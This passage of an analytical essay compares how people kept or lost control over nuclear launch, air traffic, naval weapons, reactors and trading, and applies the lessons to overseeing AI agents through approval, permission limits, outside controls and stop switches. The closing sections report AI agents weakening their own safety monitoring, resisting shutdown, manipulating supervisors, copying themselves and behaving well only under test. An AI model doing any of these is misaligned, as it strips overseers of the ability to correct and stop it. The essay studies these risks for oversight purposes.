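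Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pump fails. The shutdown has to begin within 10 seconds, so a machine starts it. A tank then supplies backup water for 90 minutes, and somebody has to connect a second tank before the first runs dry. Connecting it takes 15 minutes. The designers aren't allowed to assume that operators will act before minute 30, so they plan for the second tank to be ready at minute 45, which is 45 minutes before the first runs dry. If the first tank held only 40 minutes of water, the designers would have to enlarge it or automate the connection.

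ONR describes the 30-minute figure as a design principle, based on the premise that people make the most mistakes just after a fault begins, when many alarms arrive at once and they do not yet understand what is happening. Nobody derived the figure by measuring operators. European regulators let designers rely on faster action only if the designers can justify it and operators regularly practise it in a full simulator. ONR also accepts that a crane driver may react sooner, because the driver is already engaged in the task and the right response is always to stop.

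A missile took about half an hour to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States. ONR considers half an hour too short to depend on a trained operator, yet the United States depended on a president to decide in a fraction of that time. The time available therefore cannot by itself explain who makes a decision.

Both arrangements make the safer state easy to reach. Either a machine or an operator can shut down a reactor alone. A launch on warning needs both a warning and a person's order, so it does not happen if the sensors detect nothing or the president withholds the order. Similarly, a railway signal turns green only if both the signaller and the interlocking allow it.

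### Seven candidate explanations and a rival

Each of these features could plausibly keep people in control, and each makes a prediction:

- A mistaken action causes irreversible loss. Officials then want a person to check the machine first, so people should keep decisions to launch or shoot and give up those that somebody can undo.
- The law holds one person accountable. That person will be reluctant to answer for a machine's choice, so people should keep control wherever the law names a decision-maker.
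- The operator does not compete on speed. A monopoly can work more slowly than technology allows without losing customers, so people should last longer in public services than in markets or war.
- An outside body must approve new equipment, and the supplier has to prove it safe. Broad systems that are hard to test should stall, while narrow ones get through.
- The operators are organised. They can bargain, lobby or strike, so unionised work should stay in human hands longer.
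- Investigators can get rules changed after an accident. Where automation contributed to accidents, control should return to people.
- Engineers can lengthen the time budget. If a missile can survive an attack or a train can wait at a signal, nobody needs a faster decision-maker, so people should keep control where engineers can add time.

The rival explanation is that people kept control because automation did not work or cost too much, not because anyone resisted it, and that automation will arrive once engineers solve those problems. If so, we should find no cases of officials turning down automation that was cheap and worked.

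The table compares four decisions over which people kept substantial control with the four tasks that machines took over. The entries are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| | Nuclear launch | Separating aircraft | Choosing train routes | Firing ships' missiles | Last-second collision avoidance | Driving closed metros | Executing trades | Reactor shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
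| Who chooses the action | Person | Person | Person, often through software | Person or machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| A mistaken action does more harm than a delay | Yes | Partly | No | Varies | No | No | No | No |
| One person is accountable | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| No competition on speed | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside approval | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
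| Organised operators | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Varies |
| Investigations changed rules | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers can add time | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Automation fell short or cost too much | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |

### Features that do not separate the cases

Competition on speed explains well why trading was automated, but it explains few other cases. Rival states compete on speed in war, yet people still order nuclear launches. Metros and power stations were automated without that pressure. Freedom from such competition is therefore neither necessary for human control nor enough to preserve it.

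The same is true of organised operators. Missile crews and sailors have no union to defend their role, and Paris automated metro line 1 despite strong transport unions. Unions may still matter within a field. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, reports that in the 1990s, after several public failures of new FAA technology, the Clinton administration gave controllers a legal say in the design and introduction of new systems. That was too late to explain much about AERA, the automation plan that collapsed in 1994, but it may help explain why controllers kept making the decisions afterwards. If, as the union says, the FAA introduced its AI planning tool in 2026 without consulting it, the right cannot be very strong.

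Accountability fits the cases better, since somebody was at least partly accountable in all four where people kept control. But an airline captain is accountable too, and still has to follow TCAS. A British licence condition requires qualified people to control and supervise any reactor operation that may affect safety, and regulators consider this compatible with automatic shutdown. Accountability mostly determines who approves a machine's settings. An Aegis captain approves the doctrine statements, and a broker's chief executive certifies the trading controls, but neither has to approve each shot or trade.

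Outside approval slows some kinds of automation and helps others. The National Research Council's 1998 panel explained why software with a broad scope is hard to certify. Engineers who test a physical device at two nearby settings can usually assume that it works in between, but they can't assume this of software, because one unusual sequence of inputs can produce completely different behaviour. The panel's example was an Airbus A330 that crashed at Toulouse in 1994 during a simulated engine failure, when the autopilot kept flying as though both engines had full power.

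The panel also criticised the use of precise reliability figures as design targets, as the FAA had done for its Advanced Automation System. It pointed out that no analyst would have predicted that a construction worker with a digger would cut the power to New York's radar control facility. TCAS was easier to test and approve because it had one narrow function. Certification therefore helps to explain why machines were given a role in the last half minute before a possible collision but not control of air traffic as a whole. It cannot explain why people kept control of nuclear launch, where no outside body's approval was required.

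Accident investigations changed rules in almost every case, sometimes giving people more control and sometimes less. Pilots had to obey their collision-avoidance system over the controller after the Überlingen collision, while the Washington Metro went back to manual driving after the Fort Totten crash. Investigators try to prevent a repeat of the last accident, so the effect on human control depends on what went wrong.

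### The cost of error and the cost of delay

Two rows together fit the cases best. People kept control where a mistaken action could do more harm than a delay, or where automation did not work well enough or cost too much. In all four tasks that machines took over, a mistaken action was usually less dangerous than a delay, and the automation worked well enough to use.

The comparison between error and delay can be written as a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is real, *F* the harm from acting on a false one, and *D* the extra harm from waiting for a person to check a real one. If the person always judges correctly, acting at once does less harm on average when

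*pD* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *D*)

Suppose a needless reactor shutdown does 1 unit of harm and a late one does 1,000. The machine should then shut the reactor down even if only one warning in 1,000 is real. For a nuclear launch, suppose launching on a false alarm does 1,000 units of harm and waiting during a real attack does 1, because submarines can retaliate later. The machine should then launch only if the warning is more than 99.9 percent likely to be real. In 1969 Lawrence Lynn thought that a good new satellite might give one false alarm a year. If a real attack came once a century, only about 1 percent of the satellite's warnings would be real.

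This rule combines two of the seven features. Irreversible loss raises *F*, while engineering that adds time lowers *D*. Submarines at sea made waiting much less dangerous, though a mistaken launch would have been just as terrible. The rule leaves out human error, which would strengthen the case for the machine if counted, and the possibility that a threat of automatic retaliation deters an attack.

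Choosing train routes fits the explanation least well. Neither a poor choice nor a short delay is usually dangerous, so the rule does little to settle who should choose. Signallers probably kept the task because automatic route setting handled disruption badly, which is why the last row of the table is marked "partly". If the software was good enough, this case counts against the explanation.

Even a rule that matched all eight cases would deserve limited confidence. Eight features make 28 pairs, and each pair can form eight simple rules, such as "A or B" or "A but not B". If coin tosses decided each yes or no in the table, 100 such tables would together contain about 28 rules that matched all eight cases. The real table also has entries like "partly" and "varies", which make it easier to find a match.

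Comparisons within one field are more convincing, because the law, the employer and the workforce stay largely the same:

- President Reagan's 1981 directive treated bombers and missiles differently on the same warning, because only the bombers could turn back.
- Aegis captains leave automatic firing off for months in peacetime and can switch it on for a mass attack, when waiting would cost far more.
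- Operators on the Washington Metro drive by hand when people are working on the line, because a mistake is then more likely to kill somebody.

Patriot is an exception. Its batteries ran in automatic mode in 2003 while thousands of friendly aircraft were flying, so a mistaken shot could clearly do great harm. Commanders restricted the system only after it had shot down two aircraft. An organisation responds to the harm from an error only when someone in it notices that harm and has the authority to act. Accountability and investigations probably matter most in making that happen.

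### Did anyone refuse automation that worked?

The deflationary explanation is strongest for air traffic control, where the FAA gave up AERA 3 along with a computer system that was late and far over budget. It is weak for nuclear launch, because connecting a warning computer to the missiles would have been much easier than automating air traffic control, yet no American government is known to have done it. It also fails for LOCAAS, a weapon designed to search for targets, which passed its tests but which Pentagon leaders declined to field.

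Nelson, who worked on AERA, found that the new system would not reduce the FAA's costs, but he doubts that earlier systems saved money either. His examples are SAGE, a computerised air defence network from 1958, and the first large computers for en route control, which entered service in 1973. The government paid for both. If he is right, the lack of savings alone cannot have stopped AERA, and the tighter federal budgets of the 1980s and 1990s must have made the difference. However, he did not analyse SAGE's costs, so his view of it is only an impression.

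Some of Nelson's colleagues blamed the attempt to change too much at once, which they called a "big bang". He disagrees, and says the people involved never agreed on what had gone wrong. Vaughan's history partly supports his colleagues. According to *The air traffic control system and ethno-cognition* (2023), a review of her book *Dead Reckoning*, she found that the system nearly always changed through small patches and that the few attempts at a complete redesign failed. AERA 3 may therefore have failed because it was a redesign. In that case, it would have failed even if it had left every decision with controllers, and automation introduced in small pieces would meet much less resistance.

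### Perrow, high-reliability theory and Sagan

Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether any organisation can run a dangerous, fast-moving system safely. They mostly wanted to explain accidents, so their theories only indirectly help explain why people kept control.

*Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a discussion of Charles Perrow's pessimistic classic *Normal Accidents* (1984), singles out interactive complexity and tight coupling. The first means that a system's parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and the second that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that no single broken part explains, however good its staff. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict rules set in advance, and an organisation cannot fully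 have both.

Knight Capital fits Perrow's theory well, since its staff spread the fault while trying to stop it. Überlingen fits too, because several failures coincided that night, each probably survivable alone. Air traffic control as a whole fits less well, since it handles huge numbers of flights with very few collisions. Perrow thought that better organisation and technology had made it less complex and less tightly coupled. His explanation is consistent with the idea that engineers preserve human control by adding time, but it also makes the theory hard to refute if any safe system can be classified as loosely coupled in hindsight.

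In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1998), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, a group at Berkeley, noted that air traffic control and aircraft carriers had long records of safe operation, although most research expected organisations doing hazardous work under severe time pressure to fail spectacularly at some point. The group attributed these records to technical expertise, a high priority on safety and constant attention to small problems.

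Their method has the same weakness as a list of fields where people kept control, because they chose the organisations for their good records. Roberts adds in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the units they first studied were parts of larger organisations and did not necessarily represent the whole. A carrier's flight deck may run well in a navy that makes serious mistakes elsewhere. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a study of air traffic control, found a gap between the theory and actual practice.

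High-reliability theory also explains how people do a job well, but not why they still have it. Aircraft carriers and power stations both have skilled crews, but only the power stations automated their fastest safety decision. Reliability may still help operators defend their role. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, uses the theory to argue that air traffic control depends on adaptable people, and quotes an ICAO principle that humans will play an "essential and, where necessary, central role". However, the federation represents controllers, and the words "where necessary" allow for plenty of automation.

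Scott Sagan, the political scientist who studied the American false alarms, tested both theories on nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He considered this a hard test for Perrow's theory, because no accident had ever started a war or set off a nuclear explosion. But he found a long series of close calls, and evidence that military organisations had played down problems instead of learning from them. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better.

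One of his cases was the B-52 bomber that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 with nuclear weapons on board. Crews circled near Thule in such bombers to guard against false warnings, since they could check whether its warning radar was still there if communications failed. If a weapon had exploded in the crash and destroyed the radar, commanders could have mistaken the explosion for the start of a Soviet attack.

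Sagan's findings weaken the idea that investigations protect human control in nuclear command. The military mostly investigated itself and had reasons to keep the results quiet. Hart and Goldwater's inquiry for the Senate was more independent, but it came only after false alarms had become public. An automatic launch system would have depended on the same sensors, with no one to doubt them, so Sagan's evidence does not show that automation would have been safer.

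### Vaughan's controllers

Vaughan began her fieldwork at four facilities in and around Boston in 2000 and returned in 2017, after the FAA had introduced new automation. She found that controllers constantly adapt standard rules and equipment to local conditions, and she credits this with much of the system's resilience.

In 2004 the FAA moved Boston's approach controllers and those from Manchester, New Hampshire, into one large, bright room. They were used to small, dark rooms where they sat close enough to overhear one another. One compared the change to moving "from a shoe box to an airplane hangar". A ring of desks in the middle kept supervisors from reaching controllers quickly. Managers, union representatives and controllers redesigned the room together. They split the ring into two smaller ones with more exits, and reorganised the airspace so that Manchester's controllers did not have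 to handle Boston's harder traffic until they had learned it.

The most dramatic evidence comes from 11 September 2001, when controllers landed 4,395 aircraft in two hours and fifteen minutes, or about 33 a minute, according to Au. Nobody had ever practised clearing the whole airspace. One controller explained that they improvised from a base of structure and routine.

Vaughan goes further in Columbia News' *The Complex World of Air Traffic Controllers* (2022), which presents controllers' work as something technology will probably never replace. Much of that work is negotiating as aircraft pass from one controller's airspace to another's, where conditions differ. This describes the present job well but is a weaker argument about the future. Airspace is divided into so many sectors partly because one person can follow only a limited number of aircraft. AERA 3 would have planned across several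 sectors at once, which would have removed some of the negotiation rather than automating it.

Air traffic controllers were unionised and used to arguing openly with managers and with one another, which Vaughan thinks helped the FAA catch problems early. She compares the FAA with NASA's shuttle programme, which was also a government monopoly with a tight schedule and too little money. The programme lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and investigators of the second accident concluded that NASA had not fixed the causes of the first. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers at a contractor advised against launching in the cold, but four of the contractor's managers overruled them. Vaughan's explanation is plausible, but the shuttle was an experimental vehicle, whereas airliners are standard machines with millions of flights behind them. This difference alone could account for much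 of the gap in safety.

Vaughan also lists loss of skill through automation among the dangers for any such system. The FAA hired almost no new controllers from 1992 to 2004, then shortened training to catch up. She told Au that the new controllers could not cope when aircraft left their automated routes. People can lose control this way without anyone deciding to automate their job, and none of the seven features would necessarily prevent it.

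### Mindell and the return to mixed systems

David Mindell, an MIT historian of technology who has also worked on underwater robots, gives a different reason why people stay. In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), he argues that full autonomy is a myth and that the most useful machines combine automation with human control. Engineers often start by imagining a robot that works alone, but they add communication links and ways to intervene once it has to do something valuable among people and other vehicles, because its users want to know what it is doing and to redirect it. On the Apollo landings, a computer kept the lunar module stable while the astronauts steered it to a safe spot.

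AERA began as a plan for automatic control and became a set of aids, roughly as Mindell would expect. Aegis captains can likewise choose among several levels of automation. Mindell's account has an advantage over the deflationary one because it predicts that better technology will produce better mixtures of human and automatic control, not simply fewer people.

Reactor shutdown and TCAS are harder to reconcile with Mindell's claim. Engineers gave both machines a narrow task and almost complete authority over it, and later experience did not lead regulators to return that authority to people. Each machine still works inside a larger system that people run, since operators restart the reactor and controllers take over again after the manoeuvre. Mindell could point to this in reply, but it would make his claim much weaker, because almost any automatic device belongs to some larger system with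 people in it, and those people may be a long way from the decision that matters.

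## Whether the same features could keep people in control of AI systems

Mindell expects engineers to keep adding ways for people to step in, because users want to redirect their machines. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something similar of AI. Other researchers expect competition to push people out of one decision after another until they control nothing important.

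### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electric power because they first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous, since complex software can pass its tests and still fail in use. Their example is a tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases.

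"AI as Normal Technology" argues that few tasks need superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow tools for the fast part and people control the rest. Automatic reactor shutdown and TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, both fit this description. The paper also predicts that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work, mainly because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using.

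Their recent statements are more guarded. Narayanan (2026) said in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI automating AI research. In 2025, he and Kapoor had written that keeping control did not require "drastic policy interventions". In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that adapting to advanced AI would require "dramatic institutional change". Adaptation is a different goal from control, but the later text relies less on existing institutions.

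The forecast of slow adoption already looks doubtful in one of the five fields. The FAA announced a national rollout of its AI planning tool only seven weeks after first using it. But controllers still make the decisions, so this is stronger evidence against the forecast about speed than against the one about control.

### Competition that removes people step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any sudden takeover. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces human labour and thought, that need weakens, and votes and purchases may not be enough to keep governments and companies serving people. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Robert Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that this could happen even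 if every AI system faithfully followed its operator's goals. He put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reported in October 2026 that researchers wanted preparations to start immediately.

Hendrycks describes how the process might work inside a company:

1. Staff carefully check what an AI system produces.
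2. Months pass without a correction, so the company drops the checks to save money.
3. It gives the system vaguer goals, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.
4. Companies that refuse to do the same lose business to those that do.

Hendrycks considers this a form of natural selection. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some kinds spread faster than others. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so he expects it to do better and to be imitated.

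The second step is believable, given how the Army relaxed its Patriot training after 1991. But natural selection favours whatever the environment rewards, and governments can change the rewards. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, the most cautious of four companies, became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are a small sample, though, and the outcome depended on a regulator willing to take away a licence.

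Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, reject the idea that AI has an internal logic that favours automating everything. They argue that researchers and companies could put more effort into systems that work with people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that stories of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress. AERA's cancellation shows that progress can stop, but only one agency was buying AERA. Many companies and countries are developing AI, so cancelling one project would matter much less.

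*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that governments could tax AI systems' earnings at more than 50 percent and give the money to people, who would then still decide what companies produce. This would work only while governments continued to answer to people, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would.

### What these authors take from the earlier cases

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses nuclear false alarms to argue that people should stay in control of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. The American alarms support only part of that conclusion, because they are better evidence for the value of independent sensors than for the value of human judgement.

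*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses Perimeter as a warning against AI systems that commit their owners to a threat with no way to back down. It also cites the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, saying that the operators had a minute to override the system and chose to trust it. Both cases involved more human control than the paper suggests, because Perimeter kept a duty crew and, by Scharre's account, an officer decided to fire the Patriot.

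*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says that human control was "necessary" to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI would allow the same kind of disobedience. "Necessary" is too strong, given Podvig's doubts about how much Petrov's decision mattered, but the question is a good one. Petrov could reject the computer's warning because assessing it was part of his job, and an organisation that sends such warnings straight to commanders removes that job.

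Narayanan and Kapoor cite the trading curbs that followed the 2010 flash crash as evidence that regulators can respond to new dangers. But the regulators acted only after the crash, and exchanges could cancel many of the bad trades. Learning from accidents works less well when the damage from the first one can't be undone.

### Approving each action

Many AI agents stop to ask their user for permission as they work, much as a launch needs a president's authorisation. But the user may get dozens of requests in an afternoon, while a president may never have to decide on a launch.

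*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to Bainbridge's argument about skill loss, and recommend deliberate pauses, rotating the people who supervise, and regular practice without AI. Some of their evidence comes from programmers' own accounts, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

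Narayanan and Kapoor also reject having a person approve every action as a general solution. They think that either the person will approve actions without really checking them, or the product will lose out to a cheaper and less safe one, which is close to what Hendrycks predicts.

### AI as an adviser

Air traffic controllers make decisions with advice from machines, and AI already gives this kind of advice in the FAA's planning tool and the military's Maven system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses air traffic control to illustrate a framework for human oversight. Its examples include AI that predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, finds future conflicts and recommends solutions. Such a system might create a new conflict while solving another, or lack information the controller has.

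It also says that controllers would no longer have to work out flight paths in their heads. That would save effort, but controllers need a mental picture of those paths to notice the failures it lists. A centre could have its controllers solve some conflicts before seeing the computer's answer, as the West Point cadets did with aircraft.

### Limits outside the model

Railway interlocking prevents a signaller from setting an unsafe route. The equivalent for AI is ordinary software or hardware that blocks certain actions whatever the model outputs. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "least privilege", a rule from computer security that gives each user or program only the access it needs. For example, an agent that summarises contracts should be able to read them but not to change or send them.

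Companies have long used such controls on staff and ordinary software. It is less clear how strictly companies apply them to AI agents, and an agent with little access is also less useful.

Interlocking works because engineers can define a collision with a short list of conditions. They can also write rules such as "never delete a backup" or "never pay a new supplier", but they cannot write a similar rule for "never give bad advice". Limits imposed from outside an AI system will therefore protect people best where harm depends on a specific action, such as making a payment, using a password or opening a valve.

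### Permissions set in advance

An Aegis crew decides before a fight what the ship may shoot at. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends something similar for AI, combining "bounded permissions" with automatic monitoring and tested procedures for responding to trouble.

How much such permissions restrict an agent depends on its design. On the scale that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2025, a multi-step agent chooses which functions to run, when and how, but people decide which functions exist. A fully autonomous agent can write and run new code beyond any limits set beforehand. A coding agent on a sealed-off computer falls between the two, because it writes its own code but people control what the code can reach.

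People also give agents instructions in ordinary language. A doctrine statement refers to things a radar can measure, such as height and speed, whereas "keep costs down" leaves a lot to interpretation. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) points out that a user who gives an agent a goal also lets it decide how to pursue that goal. A small mistake can then spread through several connected systems. Crews test their doctrine with the weapons disabled, and companies could similarly test an agent's instructions with its payments and messages switched off.

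### Stop controls and the rules on them

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the people overseeing such a system must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or reverse it when necessary. Article 14 also calls for a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state.

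These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act exempts purely military systems. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind list what supervisors must do but do not address whether anyone could do it at every decision.

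Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements a voluntary White House accord from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after that deadline. Unless the standards require auditors to try stopping a running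 system, the auditors could repeat the mistake of Knight Capital's compliance staff, who mostly checked that controls existed.

### An agent that buys supplies

Fortune reported in December 2026 that Dots, OpenAI's consumer agent, can already make purchases through accounts its user connects. In a hypothetical example, a factory uses a similar agent to place 100 orders a day, averaging $300 each.

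If a buyer spends five minutes checking each order, approval takes more than eight hours a day. The factory then saves almost nothing by using the agent, so the buyer will probably come under pressure to check less. If only orders above $2,000 needed approval, the buyer might have three to check a day, with 20 minutes for each. But the agent could split a $6,000 order into four of $1,500, perhaps only because small orders go through faster. The limit therefore has to apply to the total value of orders sent to each supplier.

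The factory could instead use the agent as an adviser that compares offers and drafts orders for the buyer to send. To catch a mistake, the buyer would have to check something other than the agent's summary, such as the shelves or the supplier's price list.

The factory could set an outside limit by telling its bank to refuse payments to unlisted suppliers and any spending above $50,000 a day. The agent must not be able to change these settings. If the bank's computer loses the list of suppliers, it should refuse every payment, unlike the computer on the Cambrian line, which let trains go faster when speed limits were missing.

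Managers could also decide in advance which parts the agent may reorder and how low stocks must fall before it does. They could test these rules on last year's records with payments switched off. They could also prepare a broader set of rules for a supply emergency, as Aegis crews do for a mass attack.

To stop the agent, staff would freeze its account and cancel orders that have not shipped. The time they have is roughly

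time budget = loss the factory can absorb ÷ rate of loss

Suppose the factory can absorb a loss of $200,000, and a fault makes the agent repeat a $1,000 order 20 times a minute:

| | Fastest rate of loss | Time to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No outside limit | $20,000 a minute | 10 minutes |
| Bank limit of $50,000 a day | $50,000 a day | About 4 days |

The bank's limit gives an accountant who checks the account every morning enough time to stop the agent. Without the limit, somebody has to notice the fault and act within ten minutes, which is too fast for most people. Knight's staff took 45 minutes.

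These measures might not stop the agent from buying the wrong grade of bolt from an approved supplier at a reasonable price, so someone has to inspect the bolts.

### Rival firms and states

Competition on speed removed people from individual trades. But European rules require trading firms to have kill switches, so no firm there can gain an advantage by leaving one out. A similar rule for AI agents could protect companies that want to keep people in control from rivals that do not.

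Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument using older industries. American steamboat operators, meatpackers and clothing factories competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear more of the cost. The argument is weaker where nobody can trace the harm to a product, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede about social media. A duplicated payment is much easier to trace to a purchasing agent than a gradual loss of skill among buyers is.

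No regulator can impose such a rule on rival states. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a country that adopts unsafe AI mostly harms itself. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, whose accidents mainly threatened their own people. However, they exclude military AI from their analysis, where the case for a race is strongest. Keating reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command around the end of September 2026 to oversee the use of drones and AI.

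Missile submarines made it safer to wait. The nearest AI equivalent is what Kapoor and colleagues call resilience. If a power grid can keep running through a cyberattack, its operators have time to decide how to respond. Resilience helps a defender, but it does little for an air force that wants to strike 1,000 targets in a day.

Chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing requires little of them, but it suggests that they do not expect companies to slow down one at a time.

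### Open-ended tasks

Unlike TCAS, which has one narrow job, an agent that browses the web, writes code and sends messages can encounter situations that nobody could list in advance. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing an agent beforehand therefore cannot replace supervising it while it works.

Regulators could certify a particular use of an AI model rather than the model itself. For example, they might approve an agent to reorder listed parts within a budget, even if the underlying model can do many other things. Limits outside the model would then have to keep the agent to that job.

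It also helps to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, as Kapoor, Narayanan and others have proposed (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). If two agents each complete 90 percent of tasks, one that always fails on the same tenth is much easier to supervise, because its owner can learn to give those tasks to a person. One that fails at random has only a 35 percent chance of completing ten tasks in a row (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

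People also do open-ended work, and nobody tests a trainee controller on every possible traffic situation. Instead, trainees earn responsibility gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to give AI systems responsibility in the same way, trusting them with important tasks only after they have proved reliable on less critical ones. Yet Hendrycks describes people losing control through almost the same process, in which a system does well for months and its owner stops checking it as a result. The disagreement is about whether a good record on ordinary days predicts behaviour in unusual conditions. For example, Patriot's reputation from 1991 did not prepare its crews for the crowded skies of 2003.

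### Copies and updates

Engineers rarely changed the machines in the earlier cases, but an AI company can replace a model overnight for millions of users, and every copy can share the same fault. Hendrycks adds that because AI systems can be copied and modified quickly, people have little time to correct a bad trend.

Frequent updates also weaken the evidence from testing. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure, since

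(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A company that updates its model every month would have to run about 1,000 such tests a day and would finish just as the next version arrived. The tests also have to resemble the real work.

AI systems are easier to test and repair in some ways because they can be copied. A tester can run thousands of copies at once, and a company can send a repair to all of them on the same day. By contrast, Europe took more than 13 years after the Überlingen collision to require better logic in TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. A regulator could let companies make urgent repairs immediately but require new tests before an update gives a system more authority.

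Shared faults are harder to deal with when one model checks another, because two copies of the same model may miss the same error. The check therefore needs different evidence or a different method.

### The cost of switching off

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to provide its services afterwards. Hendrycks expects some agents to make themselves part of power grids and financial systems for this reason. This can also happen without the agent intending it. If the factory dismisses its buyers and keeps three days' worth of parts in stock, it can freeze the agent's account for only three days before production stops.

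This is the "point of no return" that OTA feared in air traffic control. The obvious response is to keep a fallback and practise using it. The controllers who cleared American airspace on 11 September 2001 could improvise because they handled aircraft every day. People who had not done a job for five years would struggle to take it over again at short notice.

A fallback also costs money, so companies under competitive pressure may skip it unless a regulator requires all of them to have one. Companies can reduce the cost by stopping only part of a system. The factory might block new suppliers and large orders while the agent keeps buying routine parts.

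### Systems that resist shutdown

Some of the earlier machines failed dangerously, but none of them worked against the people trying to stop it. Hendrycks expects some AI agents to resist being stopped, because an agent can pursue its goals only while it is running. Such an agent might persuade its supervisors that an off switch is unnecessary. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the safety monitoring meant to watch them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

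Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misbehaviour by AI a "speculative" risk and treat deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. They also expect a dangerously literal or reckless system to fail on minor tasks before anyone gives it major ones. This last argument is weaker for a system that behaves well only during testing, and they acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models.

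Training models to accept shutdown, as Microsoft's draft proposes, is worth doing, but a stop control should also work when that training fails. A bank's freeze on an agent's account works without the software's cooperation, as does the key on an Aegis ship. The agent must also have no access to the freeze, the records of its actions or the passwords of the people who monitor it.

This protects people only as long as the agent depends on equipment they control. If the agent had copied itself to other computers, neither the bank's freeze nor a switch in one data centre would stop it.

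Human control also depends on whether the AI system can manipulate the person supervising it. Hendrycks thinks capable agents will learn to manipulate their supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not become meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Researchers can test that prediction, and should do so before relying on a supervisor who talks to the system every day.
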